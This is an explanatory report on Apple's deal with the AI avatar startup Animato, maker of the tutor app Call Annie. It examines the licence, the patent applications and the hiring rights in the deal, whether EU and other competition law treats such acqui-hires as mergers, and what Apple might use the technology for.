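Language learning may be a special case, because lip movements carry information about sounds. Hazan, Sennema and colleagues (2005) trained Japanese learners of English to tell similar consonants apart, either from sound alone or with a view of the speaker's face. Seeing the face helped them distinguish "v" from "b" and "p", which look different on the lips. It did not help them hear the difference between "l" and "r", but it improved their pronunciation of both. An avatar could offer the same benefit only if its mouth moved accurately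 for each sound. Reviewers thought Annie's lip sync looked convincing, but it could look convincing without being accurate enough for learners to copy.

The evidence for giving a tutor a face is stronger for enjoyment than for learning. Van Mulken, André and Müller (1998), in *The Persona Effect*, found that people who saw an animated presenter found technical material less difficult and more entertaining, though the presenter had no effect on what they understood or remembered. Annie's users also reacted strongly, though not always with pleasure. One talked to it for two and a half hours and felt briefly uncomfortable because it seemed to be really listening. Another complained about its "creepy nods".

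Enjoyment could still lead to learning in the long run. A shy student who would never phone a human tutor might be willing to make mistakes in front of Annie, and someone who likes the calls may practise for months. A single laboratory session cannot detect that kind of benefit or show whether the appeal lasts after the novelty has gone. One AppleVis user who liked the app could easily talk to Annie for at least five minutes, but not for hours. A friendly face may also make learners more willing to accept corrections even when they are wrong, and Annie sometimes made things up.

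Animato was well placed to test all this. Users could switch off the avatar and keep the voice, so the company could have randomly assigned new users to start with or without the face, then compared how often they called and how well they spoke after a few months. Comparing video callers with owners of older iPhones, who could make only audio calls, would have been much less informative, because people with older phones may differ in age, income and app use.

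## What Apple obtained and what it did not

Under the agreement, Apple obtained different rights over each of Animato's staff, software and patent applications. The EU entry does not mention a transfer of Animato's shares, name, apps, customers or debts.

### The right to hire

Apple obtained the right to offer jobs to Animato's staff, but that does not show that anyone accepted. Road to VR reported that Apple had acquired "key talent", which goes further than the entry it reproduces. heise's *Avatars and Augmented Reality* more cautiously reported that Apple had acquired "possibly employees". Neither outlet names anyone who moved, and nor does MacRumors, so it is unknown whether Rossi or any of his colleagues now works at Apple.

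Apple could have approached Animato's engineers without an agreement with the company, because California, where both companies are based, voids almost every contract that forbids an employee to join a competitor. But the knowledge the engineers brought from Animato would have made hiring them this way difficult.

Startup employees normally sign contracts that make their code and inventions the company's property and oblige them to keep its secrets, even after they leave. Patent Leaderboard credits Rossi with 17 patents for Apple, which kept them when he left, and what he and his colleagues built at Animato would likewise normally belong to Animato. If Apple had hired them without a licence and later released a similar avatar, Animato or anyone who had since bought its assets could have sued over its trade secrets. A licence removes most of that risk and lets the engineers use what they already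 know.

Investors are another reason to involve the company. They can often veto a sale of its main assets, and they could bring a claim against a founder who arranged a job for himself while the company lost its staff. AI Grant's usual investment agreement, the SAFE, generally entitles the investor to money ahead of ordinary shareholders if the startup is sold or closes. That right is worth little if the staff have left and the company has nothing to sell. A deal lets the buyer pay the company as well as its engineers. Apple and Animato have not disclosed the price or how they divided it.

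### Whether the staff stay

Apple also has to keep the people it hires. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *DMA notifications reveal six themes in European TMT business transactions* (2026) analyses the reports that gatekeepers filed from 2023 to 2025. It calls staff departures a key risk of acqui-hires, because the people who leave may be the reason for the deal. To retain staff, it suggests deferred payments, "earn-outs" (extra payments for meeting agreed targets), incentives from the new employer, and non-compete agreements.

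A noncompete agreement would probably not help Apple. California generally bars them except for owners who sell their business, and a founder who keeps his shares and changes jobs is unlikely to qualify. Apple would have to rely on pay and work they want to do to keep people.

Retention pay gives staff a reason to stay but does not guarantee that they will, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a buyer sets aside $10 million for a startup with five engineers. It pays the company $4 million for a licence and some patent applications, and promises each engineer $1.2 million in shares, a quarter of which they receive after each year of work. Two of them leave after the first year. Each keeps $300,000 and gives up $900,000, so the buyer saves $1.8 million. But it has lost two-fifths of the team, perhaps including the only person who understood the animation code. Investors and staff may also disagree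 about such a deal, since the investors have a claim on the $4 million but not on the $6 million promised to the engineers.

Engineers in this field have attractive alternatives to Apple. According to heise, employees who join Apple through such deals sometimes leave as soon as their contracts expire. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had lured away many of Apple's AI staff, although departures had slowed by the time the Animato deal became public. The News International's *Ex-Apple researchers want to make AI voicebots feel human* (2026) reports that three former Apple researchers founded Nuance, a Seattle startup that is trying to make AI avatars respond faster and more naturally, and raised $50 million from investors. Rossi had already left Apple once to start a company. If he did return, the terms of his employment contract could matter more to the deal's value than anything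 in the EU entry.

### The non-exclusive licence

Under Apple's non-exclusive licence, Animato still owns its intellectual property and can license it to other companies. Apple cannot block those deals or sue anyone who copies the software. An exclusive licence would have barred other companies, and usually Animato itself, from using the software, and in the United States it would normally have let Apple sue over copying. An outright purchase would also have let Apple resell the software or keep it off the market. heise found it interesting that Apple had accepted a non-exclusive licence.

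For a software company, "intellectual property rights" would usually include the copyright in its code and artwork, along with trade secrets such as the methods and data used to train its neural networks. A licence from Animato gives Apple no rights to the language models that produced Call Annie's answers, because those were made by OpenAI and later also by Meta and Anthropic. Annie's original face may not have an owner, because it came from Midjourney and the US Copyright Office does not register images that AI generated without enough human authorship. Animato could still own the software that made the face move.

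The value of the licence also depends on terms that are not public. Osborne Clarke lists several that lawyers should check, including the countries and products covered, royalties, the right to sublicense, and the ownership of improvements. A licence limited to research would be worth far less to Apple than one that covered every iPhone, Mac and headset it sells worldwide. A clause on improvements could require Apple to share its own changes to the software with Animato.

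To make much use of the software, Apple would also need a copy of the source code (the version that programmers can read and change). Apple presumably received one, though the entry does not mention it. Osborne Clarke's list includes escrow, in which a neutral party keeps a copy in case the owner fails to provide it. Such a failure is a concern with a small company whose apps have all disappeared. If Animato closed and sold its code, a written licence would normally still bind the new owner.

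### The patent applications

The patent applications are the only part of Animato's technology that the entry describes Apple as acquiring outright. Trea's *Francesco Rossi*, a page in an online patent database, lists one application with Rossi as inventor and Animato as owner, US 2024/0347058, published on 17 October 2024. Its title begins "Real-time interactive voice conversation state management in large", and the next words are almost certainly "language models". Judging by its title, the one application that can be linked to Animato concerns the conversation, not the animated face.

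Here, "state" probably means the stage a conversation has reached: the user is speaking, the software is preparing a reply, the avatar is speaking, or the user has interrupted. If Annie is explaining the history of yoga and the user says "hold on", the software has to stop the voice, discard the sentences it has prepared and start listening again. Ideally, it also records how much of the answer the user heard, because otherwise the language model may refer back to something Annie never said. Many voice agents have this problem, whether or not they use an avatar.

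The title does not show which solution Animato wanted to protect, and the listing does not include the claims, the numbered sentences in which an applicant defines the invention. *Real-time system for spoken natural stylistic conversations with large language models* (2025), a granted patent in the same field, illustrates how specific an invention can be. It describes software that turns the user's speech into text and analyses its sentiment. A language model trained on example conversations then produces a reply and a cue for its style. A product infringes a claim only if it includes every element of that claim, or a close equivalent. If a claim required all these steps, a voice agent that did not analyse sentiment would probably not infringe it.

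The US patent office publishes most applications about 18 months after the first filing. Publication in October 2024 therefore suggests that Animato first filed around the middle of April 2023, shortly before it released the video app on 26 April. Filing before the release matters because an inventor who shows an invention to the public first usually loses the right to a European patent, though US law allows a one-year grace period. It is unclear whether Animato applied for patents outside the United States.

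The EU entry uses the plural, "patent applications", so Apple may have acquired others. An application that Animato first filed after July 2024 would normally still have been unpublished when Apple reported the deal in January 2026. A US applicant who does not seek patents abroad can also ask the patent office not to publish the application.

Patent examiners often reject the first version of an application. They check whether the claimed invention is of a kind that can be patented, is new, and would not have been obvious to a specialist. The applicant can argue or narrow the claims, for example by adding a step that earlier systems lacked. Narrower claims are easier to get approved but also easier for competitors to avoid.

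Examiners rejected two other companies' applications from the same period. Looking Glass Factory applied in March 2024 for a patent on conversational 3D characters. According to Prosecution Insights' *System and Method for Generating and Interacting with Conversational Three-Dimensional Subjects*, the examiner rejected it as obvious in the first decision. Helix Virtual Medicine applied a month later. Prosecution Insights' *Artificial Intelligence System for Facilitating Interactions via Digital Representations* records a "final" rejection because the application covered an ineligible kind of invention, was not new and was obvious. An applicant can still appeal against a final rejection or pay for further examination. The two examiners had approved 52% and 39% of their completed cases, respectively. These figures show that Apple could not count on getting a patent, though they don't predict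 what will happen to Animato's application.

Apple may also have to wait a long time for a decision on the applications. Of Rossi's earlier applications at Apple, one on text-to-speech became a patent 16 months after its publication, while one on memory allocation for neural networks took almost six years.

Apple cannot use a patent application to stop others from using the invention until the patent office grants the patent. Under US law, the patent's owner can then claim a reasonable royalty for use before the grant from any company that knew about the published application. The granted claims must be substantially identical to the published ones, so an applicant who narrows the claims during examination often loses this right. If the patent office refuses the application, competitors can still learn from the published description.

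### Who could use the software after signing

Suppose a language school wants to offer its students an avatar like Annie. Suppose also that the agreement between Apple and Animato contains only the three terms in the EU entry, and that the patent application covers how Animato handles interruptions.

Right after the deal, Animato can keep using its code and can license or sell it to the school, but a sale would not cancel Apple's licence. Apple can build the code into FaceTime if its licence covers that use, but it cannot pass the code on to the school without a right to sublicense. The school cannot copy the code without permission, but it can try out an avatar like Annie and write its own program that behaves similarly, because copyright protects the code and not the idea behind it.

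If the patent office grants Apple a patent on the method of handling interruptions, Apple could sue the school for using it, even if the school had written every line of its program itself. A licence bought from Animato after the deal would not protect the school, because Animato could no longer give permission to use the method. Animato would also need Apple's permission to use it in its own products. Sellers often avoid this by asking the buyer for a licence back. The entry mentions no such licence, but the full agreement may include one.

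Animato could therefore have less freedom to use and license its software after the deal. How much less would depend on the patent claims Apple obtained and how easily a programmer could work around them.

### Why these terms may have been enough for Apple

Apple has not explained why it chose this mix of terms, so any explanation is an inference. It probably had little need to own the code. Animato wrote Call Annie as a small app that relied on outside language models and used a lot of processing power. If Apple wanted to add a similar feature to an operating system, its engineers would probably rewrite most of the software, but they would need permission to learn from the old version and help from the people who made it. A non-exclusive licence and a few hires would provide both, probably for less money than an outright purchase.

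It is less clear why Apple acquired the patent applications, since a licence would have been enough to protect it from a lawsuit over Animato's inventions. A licence would normally have held even if Animato had sold the applications to someone else. Ownership also lets Apple revise the claims and sue over any patent that results. While an application is pending, its owner can file related applications with different claims based on the same description, so a company can build up several patents from one line of work. Rossi's record includes four Apple patents with the same title, "Compiling models for dedicated hardware".

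Apple is more likely to keep such patents for defence than to attack smaller companies with them. ip fray's *Apple’s acqui-hire deal with AI avatar startup Animato includes patent applications* reports that Apple has brought no patent lawsuits for more than a decade, except in retaliation. To retaliate, a company needs patents of its own, which a licence would not have given Apple. Apple's past restraint does not bind it, though. Animato may also simply have been glad to include the applications in the deal, because keeping them alive costs money and it was about to close its products.

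### Did Apple acquire Animato?

Companies usually buy a business by purchasing either its shares or its assets. The table compares the usual form of each with the Animato deal.

| | Share purchase | Asset purchase | Apple's deal with Animato |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | The company itself | The items listed in the contract | Patent applications, a licence and a right to hire |
| Who owns the software afterwards | The company, which now belongs to the buyer | The buyer, if the software is on the list | Animato |
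| What happens to the staff | They keep working for the same company | They usually need job offers from the buyer | Some may receive offers from Apple |
| Who is responsible for old debts | The company, so the cost falls on its new owner | Mostly the seller | Animato, as far as the entry shows |
| Whether the seller can continue in business | The buyer decides | It depends on what is left | Yes, though Apple's patents could restrict it |

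Apple did not legally acquire Animato. heise called the transaction an asset deal, which is accurate for the patent applications but not for the licensed software. Apple's 2025 deal with TrueMeeting, another avatar company, was closer to an ordinary asset purchase because, according to MacRumors, Apple acquired technology, intellectual property and physical assets.

The headline could still fairly describe the practical result. If Rossi and most of his engineers joined Apple, Animato would have little left except some code and the right to license it. The public evidence does not show whether they did. A more accurate headline would be "Apple buys Animato's patent applications and may hire some of its staff".

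## Whether such a deal counts as a merger

Under EU law, one company can take over another's business without buying any shares, so the deal could count as a merger even though Apple did not legally acquire Animato. Whether it does depends largely on how many of Animato's staff moved to Apple and on when and why Call Annie closed, none of which is public. Even if it was a merger, it was almost certainly far too small for the European Commission to review automatically.

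### What EU law means by a concentration

The European Commission's *EU Competition Law Rules Applicable to Merger Control* (2014) reprints the EU Merger Regulation, which applies to "concentrations". Under Article 3, a concentration arises when control of a business changes on a lasting basis, either because independent companies merge or because one company acquires control of all or part of another. A company can acquire control by buying shares or assets, by contract, "or by any other means". Control is the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a business, which can come from a right to use some of its assets.

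The European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008) sets out how the Commission interprets this definition, although the EU courts are free to disagree. Buying assets counts as a merger only if the assets form all or part of a business that is present on a market and has turnover clearly attributable to it. A customer base can be enough, and so can patents or copyrights that bring in revenue.

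The test for licences is stricter. A licence without other assets can be a concentration only if it is exclusive in at least one territory and transfers the activity that generates turnover. The Commission says non-exclusive licences cannot "constitute on their own" a business with turnover. Apple's licence from Animato could not be a concentration by itself, and the patent applications probably couldn't be either, since there is no sign that they earned anything. But the Commission can treat interdependent transactions as a single concentration, so it could consider the licence, the patent applications and the hiring together.

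The notice discusses staff mainly in connection with outsourcing. If a bank transfers its computer department to an IT company and the department keeps working only for the bank, there is no concentration. There may be one if the IT company also gets the means to serve other customers within a short time. For a service business, those means include know-how, for which the Commission's examples are "the relevant personnel and intellectual property". The Commission has therefore accepted since 2008 that staff can form part of a transferable business, although it did not write this passage with acqui-hires in mind.

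### Microsoft and Inflection

The closest precedent for Apple's deal is Microsoft's 2024 agreement with Inflection, an American startup with about 70 employees that had developed its own AI model and a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karen Simonyan. It also offered jobs to most of the staff and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. Inflection reportedly gave up any legal right to object to the hiring. *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, values the deal at $650 million.

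The European Commission (2024) concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a concentration because, in its view, Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for AI models and chatbots. The Commission also relied on Inflection's announcement, on the day of the deal, that it would switch to a different business, its "AI studio". *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says*, a Reuters report by Foo, quotes Microsoft's reply that hiring talent promotes competition and is not a merger.

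Inflection's turnover was too low for the Commission to review the deal on its own authority. In July 2024 the Commission decided that the deal met the conditions for a referral under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation and invited member states to refer the case. Seven did, though none could review the deal under its own law.

On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot refer a deal to the Commission if its own authority has no power to review it. The case concerned the purchase of GRAIL, a cancer-test developer, by Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. All seven states then withdrew their requests. The Dutch authority, ACM, explained that the Inflection deal fell below its thresholds and that it could not yet examine smaller deals. On 18 September the Commission announced that it would take no decision. Its view that the deal was a concentration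 therefore appears only in a press release, and no court has reviewed it.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further in one respect. According to Bird & Bird, it found that Microsoft had acquired the team's collective know-how, which "in and of itself may be sufficient to constitute an enterprise". On that reasoning, hiring a team could be a merger even without a licence. The CMA nevertheless found no harm to competition, and its *Merger Update* (2024) records the decision of 4 September not to begin an in-depth investigation.

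In November 2024, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded that Microsoft had in practice taken over Inflection by hiring almost all its staff and obtaining rights to its key technology (*Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024). It based this on Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders. German law can cover a purchase worth more than €400 million even if the target earns very little, and this deal was above that value. However, the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and the authority decided that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users to meet that requirement.

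| Authority | Was it a merger? | Could the authority review it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | No, because turnover was too low and the referrals failed | Took no decision |
| CMA (United Kingdom) | Yes | Yes | Cleared the deal |
| Bundeskartellamt (Germany) | Yes | No, because Pi had too few German users | Closed the case |

### The argument that an acqui-hire is a merger

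The Inflection case suggests an argument with four premises:

1. A company's staff are among its assets.
2. The staff and the technology together can carry on the business.
3. The change is lasting.
4. The company that loses its staff leaves the market.

If all four are true, the buyer has in effect taken over the business. Each can be disputed, and Animato fits some better than others.

Olivier Guersent, then the Commission's most senior competition official, argued that authorities should treat a workforce as an asset and not merely as a series of individual hires, PYMNTS reported. Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*, an article by competition scholars, gives a German example. When the ticketing company CTS Eventim hired booking agents from a rival, Four Artists, the artists those agents represented became CTS Eventim's customers, so part of the business moved with the agents.

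A company doesn't own its employees, who can refuse the buyer's offer, or accept it and resign a year later. This is a good reason not to treat the hiring of one engineer as a merger, but it is less convincing for a whole team. Someone who buys an advertising agency also depends on staff who may leave, and the purchase is still a merger. Whether the Animato deal counts as one depends on how many people accepted Apple's offer.

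Staff and technology may still not amount to a business. Microsoft did not need Inflection's offices or computers, because it already had its own cloud service and a chatbot, Copilot. But the Jurisdictional Notice requires turnover that belongs to the transferred business, and a court might want evidence of revenue that moved from Inflection to Microsoft, which the Commission's press release does not identify.

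The case against Apple is weakest on whether it acquired a business. Animato's engineers could probably build another Call Annie with the old code and a third-party language model. But nothing in the EU entry suggests that Apple took over the app, its name or its subscribers. If the subscribers cancelled or moved to Praktika or ChatGPT, Apple gained the ability to create a similar business without acquiring the existing one.

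It is easier to tell whether the change is lasting. For control acquired by contract, the Commission expects a very long term. The notice mentions contracts of eight years and of 10 to 15 years as long enough, and a period of three years as too short. An employee could easily leave Apple in less than three years. But the effect on the company left behind can last longer than the employment contracts. According to a Wolters Kluwer publication, a firm may reduce or stop its research after its key people leave, and it doesn't get them back when they resign from their new jobs. Apple's acquisition of the patent applications is also permanent, unlike a licence, which might expire.

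The target's departure from the market helps to show that the buyer has taken its place, although Article 3 does not require it. If Inflection had replaced its staff and kept developing Pi, the deal might have produced two competitors instead of one. If a target leaves because it was failing, the buyer has removed little competition, but that bears more on whether a merger does harm than on whether there was one.

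Animato's apps had all disappeared by May 2026, which resembles Inflection's change of business. But if Animato gave up on Call Annie before it reached an agreement with Apple, it had hardly any market position left to transfer.

| | Inflection | Animato |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Two founders hired, and offers to most of the others | Offers to "certain employees", with no public record of who accepted |
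| Technology | Its own AI model and chatbot | Avatar software that relied on other companies' language models |
| Rights to the technology | Non-exclusive licence | Non-exclusive licence and ownership of the patent applications |
| Afterwards | Announced a different business | Apps closed, at an unknown date |
| Value | $650 million | Unknown |

The missing facts could change whether the deal counts as a merger. If Animato had ten employees and two joined Apple after Call Annie had closed, the deal would be ordinary recruitment plus the acquisition of some technology. If all ten joined while people were still paying for the app, and it closed because nobody was left to run it, the deal would be very similar to Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Based on what the authorities decided about Inflection, this second version would probably be a concentration, although Apple could reasonably argue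 otherwise because no revenue was transferred.

### Whether the deal was large enough to review

A concentration needs the Commission's approval only if the companies are large enough. Under the main test in the Merger Regulation, their combined worldwide turnover must exceed €5 billion, and at least two must each have more than €250 million in the EU. An alternative test lowers these figures to €2.5 billion and €100 million but adds minimum turnovers in at least three member states. Neither test applies if every company earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

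Apple is easily large enough, but it cannot meet either test alone. Animato would have needed at least €100 million a year in revenue from the EU. At €15 a month, roughly what Call Annie charged in Britain, that would take more than 550,000 subscribers paying for a full year. AppWisp lists more than 500,000 installs of the free app in total, and many of those users probably never paid.

Germany's deal-value test is unlikely to apply either. It requires a price above €400 million and a target with substantial operations in Germany. Apple has not disclosed what it paid, but a price that high would be very surprising for a company with one documented investor and a declining app.

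Some countries also have a "call-in" power, which lets an authority demand to examine a deal below the usual thresholds if it could seriously harm competition. Bird & Bird listed eight EU countries with such powers in late 2024: Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. The Czech Republic, Finland, France and the Netherlands were considering them.

These call-in powers became more important after the Illumina ruling, because a country that can review a small deal can also refer it to the Commission. Italy had already referred Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai this way. *A new approach to competition policy*, an article by the law firm Slaughter and May, reported in late 2025 that the use of call-in powers for referrals was being challenged in the EU courts. If the Commission lost, it would have to seek a change in the law or leave most small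 deals to national authorities.

On 23 June 2026, the 27 national competition authorities and the Commission's competition department published a joint statement supporting call-in powers, as CMS's *The European Competition Network (ECN) supports merger control "call-in" mechanisms* reports. According to Willkie's *European Competition Network issues joint statement on merger call-in mechanisms* (2026), the statement covers purchases of startups, among other deals, and recommends that authorities use the powers case by case.

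An authority such as Italy's could therefore have examined Apple's deal or referred it to the Commission, if the deal counted as a merger under national law. No authority is publicly known to have done so. It would also have been hard to argue that the deal threatened competition, because learners had many other AI tutors to choose from and several companies were developing avatars.

In Towercast, the Court of Justice confirmed that authorities can also use the ban on abusing a dominant position, which doesn't depend on merger thresholds, against a takeover that escaped merger review. Commentary published by Wolters Kluwer suggests this could become important for acqui-hires. An authority would have to show that Apple was already dominant in a market the deal affected, and it is hard to see Apple as dominant in language lessons or AI avatars.

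### What Apple's report shows about the deal

Apple's report of the deal under Article 14 of the DMA is not in itself an admission that the deal was a concentration, even though Article 14 covers only intended concentrations. According to Bird & Bird, Microsoft reported its Inflection deal under Article 14 in autumn 2024, after the referrals had collapsed, and made clear in the same submission that it did not consider the deal a concentration.

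A company that is unsure whether it must report a deal has good reason to do so, since an unnecessary report is a small burden and failing to make a required one can lead to a fine. The European Commission also leaves the question open in its annual report on the DMA, where it writes that whether an acqui-hire is a concentration "requires a case-by-case analysis".

The public entry on Animato does not record whether Apple itself considered the deal a concentration. Readers can infer at most that Apple's lawyers thought the Commission might regard it as one. Even that inference is weak, because Apple may routinely report all such deals.

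### The new EU merger guidelines

The Commission published draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026 and adopted the final version on 7 December, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). They apply to mergers that companies notify from January 2027. They would not have changed the answer for Animato, because they concern a later stage. The Commission describes merger guidelines as guidance on how it assesses a merger's effect on competition. They don't change the definition in Article 3 or the turnover thresholds. The 2008 Jurisdictional Notice was still on the Commission's *Mergers Notices and Guidelines* page in June 2026.

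They do show how the Commission might judge a larger deal of this kind. The final version includes the Commission's first guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a possible rival to shut down its product. It also creates an "innovation shield" for harmless deals that involve startups or research projects.

Slaughter and May's *New EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) explains how the shield worked in the April draft. When a startup's research project overlapped with the buyer's existing products, the shield covered the deal if the two companies held no more than 40% of the market and at least three other firms had comparable projects. A buyer that did not meet these conditions could still use the shield to acquire a startup, unless it was the largest firm in the market or a gatekeeper under the DMA.

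As a gatekeeper, Apple would have to meet the ordinary conditions. It might do so for AI avatars, because many companies make them, but that would depend on how the Commission defined the market. Apple's share could be very different in a market for "avatars on headsets", for example.

The draft, examined in Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's Draft Merger Guidelines and the "Innovation Shield"*, also sets a stricter test for large companies. The Commission can object to "entrenchment", in which a dominant company gains assets that make it harder for others to enter its markets. The concern is greatest when those assets are scarce or strategically important. A small avatar team would be an unlikely example unless Apple made the technology central to the iPhone and rivals could not develop anything similar.

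The article warns that excluding gatekeepers from parts of the shield could backfire. These companies often enter each other's markets and compete hard there, and buying a startup can be the quickest way in. If Apple wanted to buy a startup and use its team to build a serious competitor to ChatGPT, blocking the purchase would keep the startup independent but could also protect OpenAI from competition.

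### The American inquiry into Nvidia and Groq

The United States is investigating whether a much larger deal of the same type was really a merger. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced an agreement with Groq, a startup that designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross, but did not buy the company. The deal was worth $17 billion, according to The News International's *DOJ probes Nvidia's $17B Groq AI licensing deal over antitrust evasion concerns* (2026).

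The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure for its Groq deal to avoid a merger review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). The department opened its inquiry shortly after the deal was announced and has formally asked Nvidia for information. It could seek fines if it finds wrongdoing, but it probably won't try to reverse the deal.

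Stanciuc explains that the case is difficult because American competition law is mainly concerned with changes in who controls a company, and Nvidia's licence did not give it control of Groq. The government would have to prove that the arrangement worked as a merger despite its form. Nvidia can answer that Groq still exists, that it can license its technology to others, and that its engineers can work wherever they like. All of this could be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before.

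The same could be said of Animato, which still owns its software but no longer has any apps. However, the two deals differ in their possible effect on competition. Groq designed chips in Nvidia's main line of business, while Animato's tutor had no obvious counterpart among Apple's products, so Apple would have had little reason to pay to remove it from the market. An American ruling against Nvidia would not bind the EU, but it could make large companies more cautious about such agreements.

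### Whether authorities should review acqui-hires

Andreas Mundt, the president of the Bundeskartellamt, argues that an acqui-hire transfers a young company's competitive potential to the buyer through its skilled employees. Reviewing such deals helps to preserve diversity in new digital markets. Consistency is another reason to review them. If buying a startup requires approval but hiring its whole team and licensing its technology does not, companies that expect regulators to object will choose the second method to avoid review.

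Supporters of stricter control also cite the record of mergers in general. *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* (Barbini and Renié, 2026), a blog post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups, the gap between prices and costs. That is a reason to look closely at mergers, but an average across all mergers is weak evidence about agreements to hire a few engineers.

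Technology companies reply that stricter control would harm the startups it is meant to protect. The industry association CCIA makes this case in *Antitrust Enforcement Over-deters Acquisitions, Squeezing Smaller Startups and Venture Capital Investors* (2025). Few startups become large independent companies, so investors often count on selling to a bigger one. If such sales become harder, investors may put less money into new startups. CCIA has an interest in the outcome, but the argument is plausible, especially for a company whose product is failing. Blocking Apple's deal would not necessarily have saved Call Annie, and it could have left Animato's investors with nothing.

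Delay can seriously harm a small team. A full EU review takes 25 working days in its first phase and up to 125 more if the Commission opens an in-depth investigation, and the companies cannot complete the deal in the meantime. A large company can wait that long, but a startup running out of money may lose its engineers first. Still, the Commission approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed in the past ten years, 95% of them without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026).

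A short, simple report for small deals would avoid most of the delay. The DMA already provides one for gatekeepers, so the stronger proposal is to keep that system and use call-in powers for the few deals that look harmful. However, companies could not be sure in advance which deals an authority would call in.

Workers who move to the buyer in such a deal usually get better pay, at least at first. But a Wolters Kluwer publication, drawing on economic research, warns that the buyer may also be eliminating a competing employer. If only a few companies need a particular skill, each such deal leaves specialists with fewer potential employers and less power to negotiate a raise. The Commission's draft guidelines also recognised harm to workers as a possible reason to object to a merger.

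A ban would harm some workers by stopping them from taking jobs they wanted. The same paper therefore suggests milder remedies. An authority could require the buyer to lend some of its new employees to a competitor for a fee, to license the technology they go on to develop, or to drop non-compete clauses from their contracts. Lending employees would be awkward, since someone who agreed to join Microsoft may not want to spend three years helping its rival. Dropping non-compete clauses would change little for Animato's staff, because nearly all such clauses are already unenforceable in California.

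Nor did Apple's deal leave avatar engineers short of employers, since rivals were busy recruiting Apple's own AI staff.

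## What Apple might use the technology and staff for

Apple has not publicly explained what it wanted from Animato. Between the first press reports in May 2026 and early December, it released a new Siri and new versions of its main operating systems, but no known report connects them with Animato.

Apple most likely wanted engineers who can make neural networks run well on its devices, though it may have had other reasons too. Animato's work fits Siri better than it fits the Vision Pro headset, more because of how Siri talks than how it looks.

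### Better Personas on Vision Pro

AppleInsider suggested that the deal might improve Personas, the lifelike avatars that represent Vision Pro users on FaceTime calls. Road to VR raised the same possibility but thought Call Annie's technology was aimed more at realistic AI avatars.

Personas deal with a problem specific to headsets, which cover the face that the caller wants to show. Before the first call, the user takes off the headset so its cameras can scan their face. During a call, the headset can capture only parts of the face, from very close and at odd angles. According to Road to VR, a downward-facing camera tracks the mouth, and sensors inside the headset track the eyes and small changes of expression. Machine-learning software combines these measurements with the scan to rebuild the whole face. Verdict's *Apple acquires TrueMeeting to boost Vision Pro capabilities* adds that a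 Persona reproduces hand movements and works in Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Webex.

An AI-driven avatar has no user's face to copy, so its software needs different inputs.

| | Persona | AI-driven face such as Annie's |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A scan of the user | A picture or 3D model chosen by the developer |
| Mouth | A camera's view of the user's mouth | An estimate from the sound of the computer's speech |
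| Eyes and eyebrows | Sensors inside the headset | Movements that the software makes up |
| Expression while listening | The user's own | An expression that the software makes up |
| What counts as a mistake | Any difference from the user's real face | Anything that looks unnatural |

The last difference matters most. If a woman raises one eyebrow at her brother's joke and her Persona raises both, the Persona is wrong, however natural it looks. Annie could raise one eyebrow, both or neither without being wrong. A team that can make a face plausible doesn't necessarily know how to make it accurate. Some skills do carry over, such as drawing a face with little computing power and keeping the lips in time with the sound. A Persona could also use the user's voice to animate the mouth when the camera can't see it well.

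Apple's earlier deal for TrueMeeting, an Israeli startup, suited Personas much better. TrueMeeting let people scan their face with a phone to create an avatar that copied their expressions and movements in real time. It had raised $45 million, and about 20 of its employees were joining Apple's development centre in Israel, according to Globes' *Apple acquires Israeli 3D avatar co TrueMeeting* (2025). Globes reported that Apple planned to use the technology in Personas, which users had criticised for looking unrealistic and unlike them.

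AppleInsider's *Apple buys two EU firms to improve Apple Intelligence, Apple Vision Pro* noted that the new version of Personas Apple showed in June 2025 looked much more natural. TrueMeeting's product closely matched Apple's, but nobody outside Apple can tell what the deal for the startup contributed, and neither company commented. The EU database dates the deal to 24 January 2025, so the team had perhaps half a year at Apple before the preview, and Apple had probably started the redesign earlier.

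Apple had already improved the realism of Personas before it reported the Animato deal. Vision Pro also looks less important than it once did. Apple has temporarily cut the headset's hardware team but is still working on the software, according to AppleInsider's *visionOS 27 adds Siri AI to your spatial computing environment* (2026). The Persona explanation would be more convincing if former Animato engineers were named as authors or inventors on Apple's Persona work.

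### What Apple's own avatar research already covers

Some of Apple's avatar patents come from work at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, where researchers developed a way to animate a digital character from a user's face in real time. Apple bought Faceshift, the company that grew out of that work, in 2015. The first patent application became public in December 2014. By April 2024 it had led to six US patents and others in Europe, China and Australia. Another US application became public that June.

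According to MacTech, which covers one of these applications, earlier systems made users hold a series of set poses, such as keeping the mouth open at a certain angle, so that the software could model their expressions. This was tiring and often took several attempts. The EPFL researchers wanted to solve this problem, and their method learns the user's face while tracking it.

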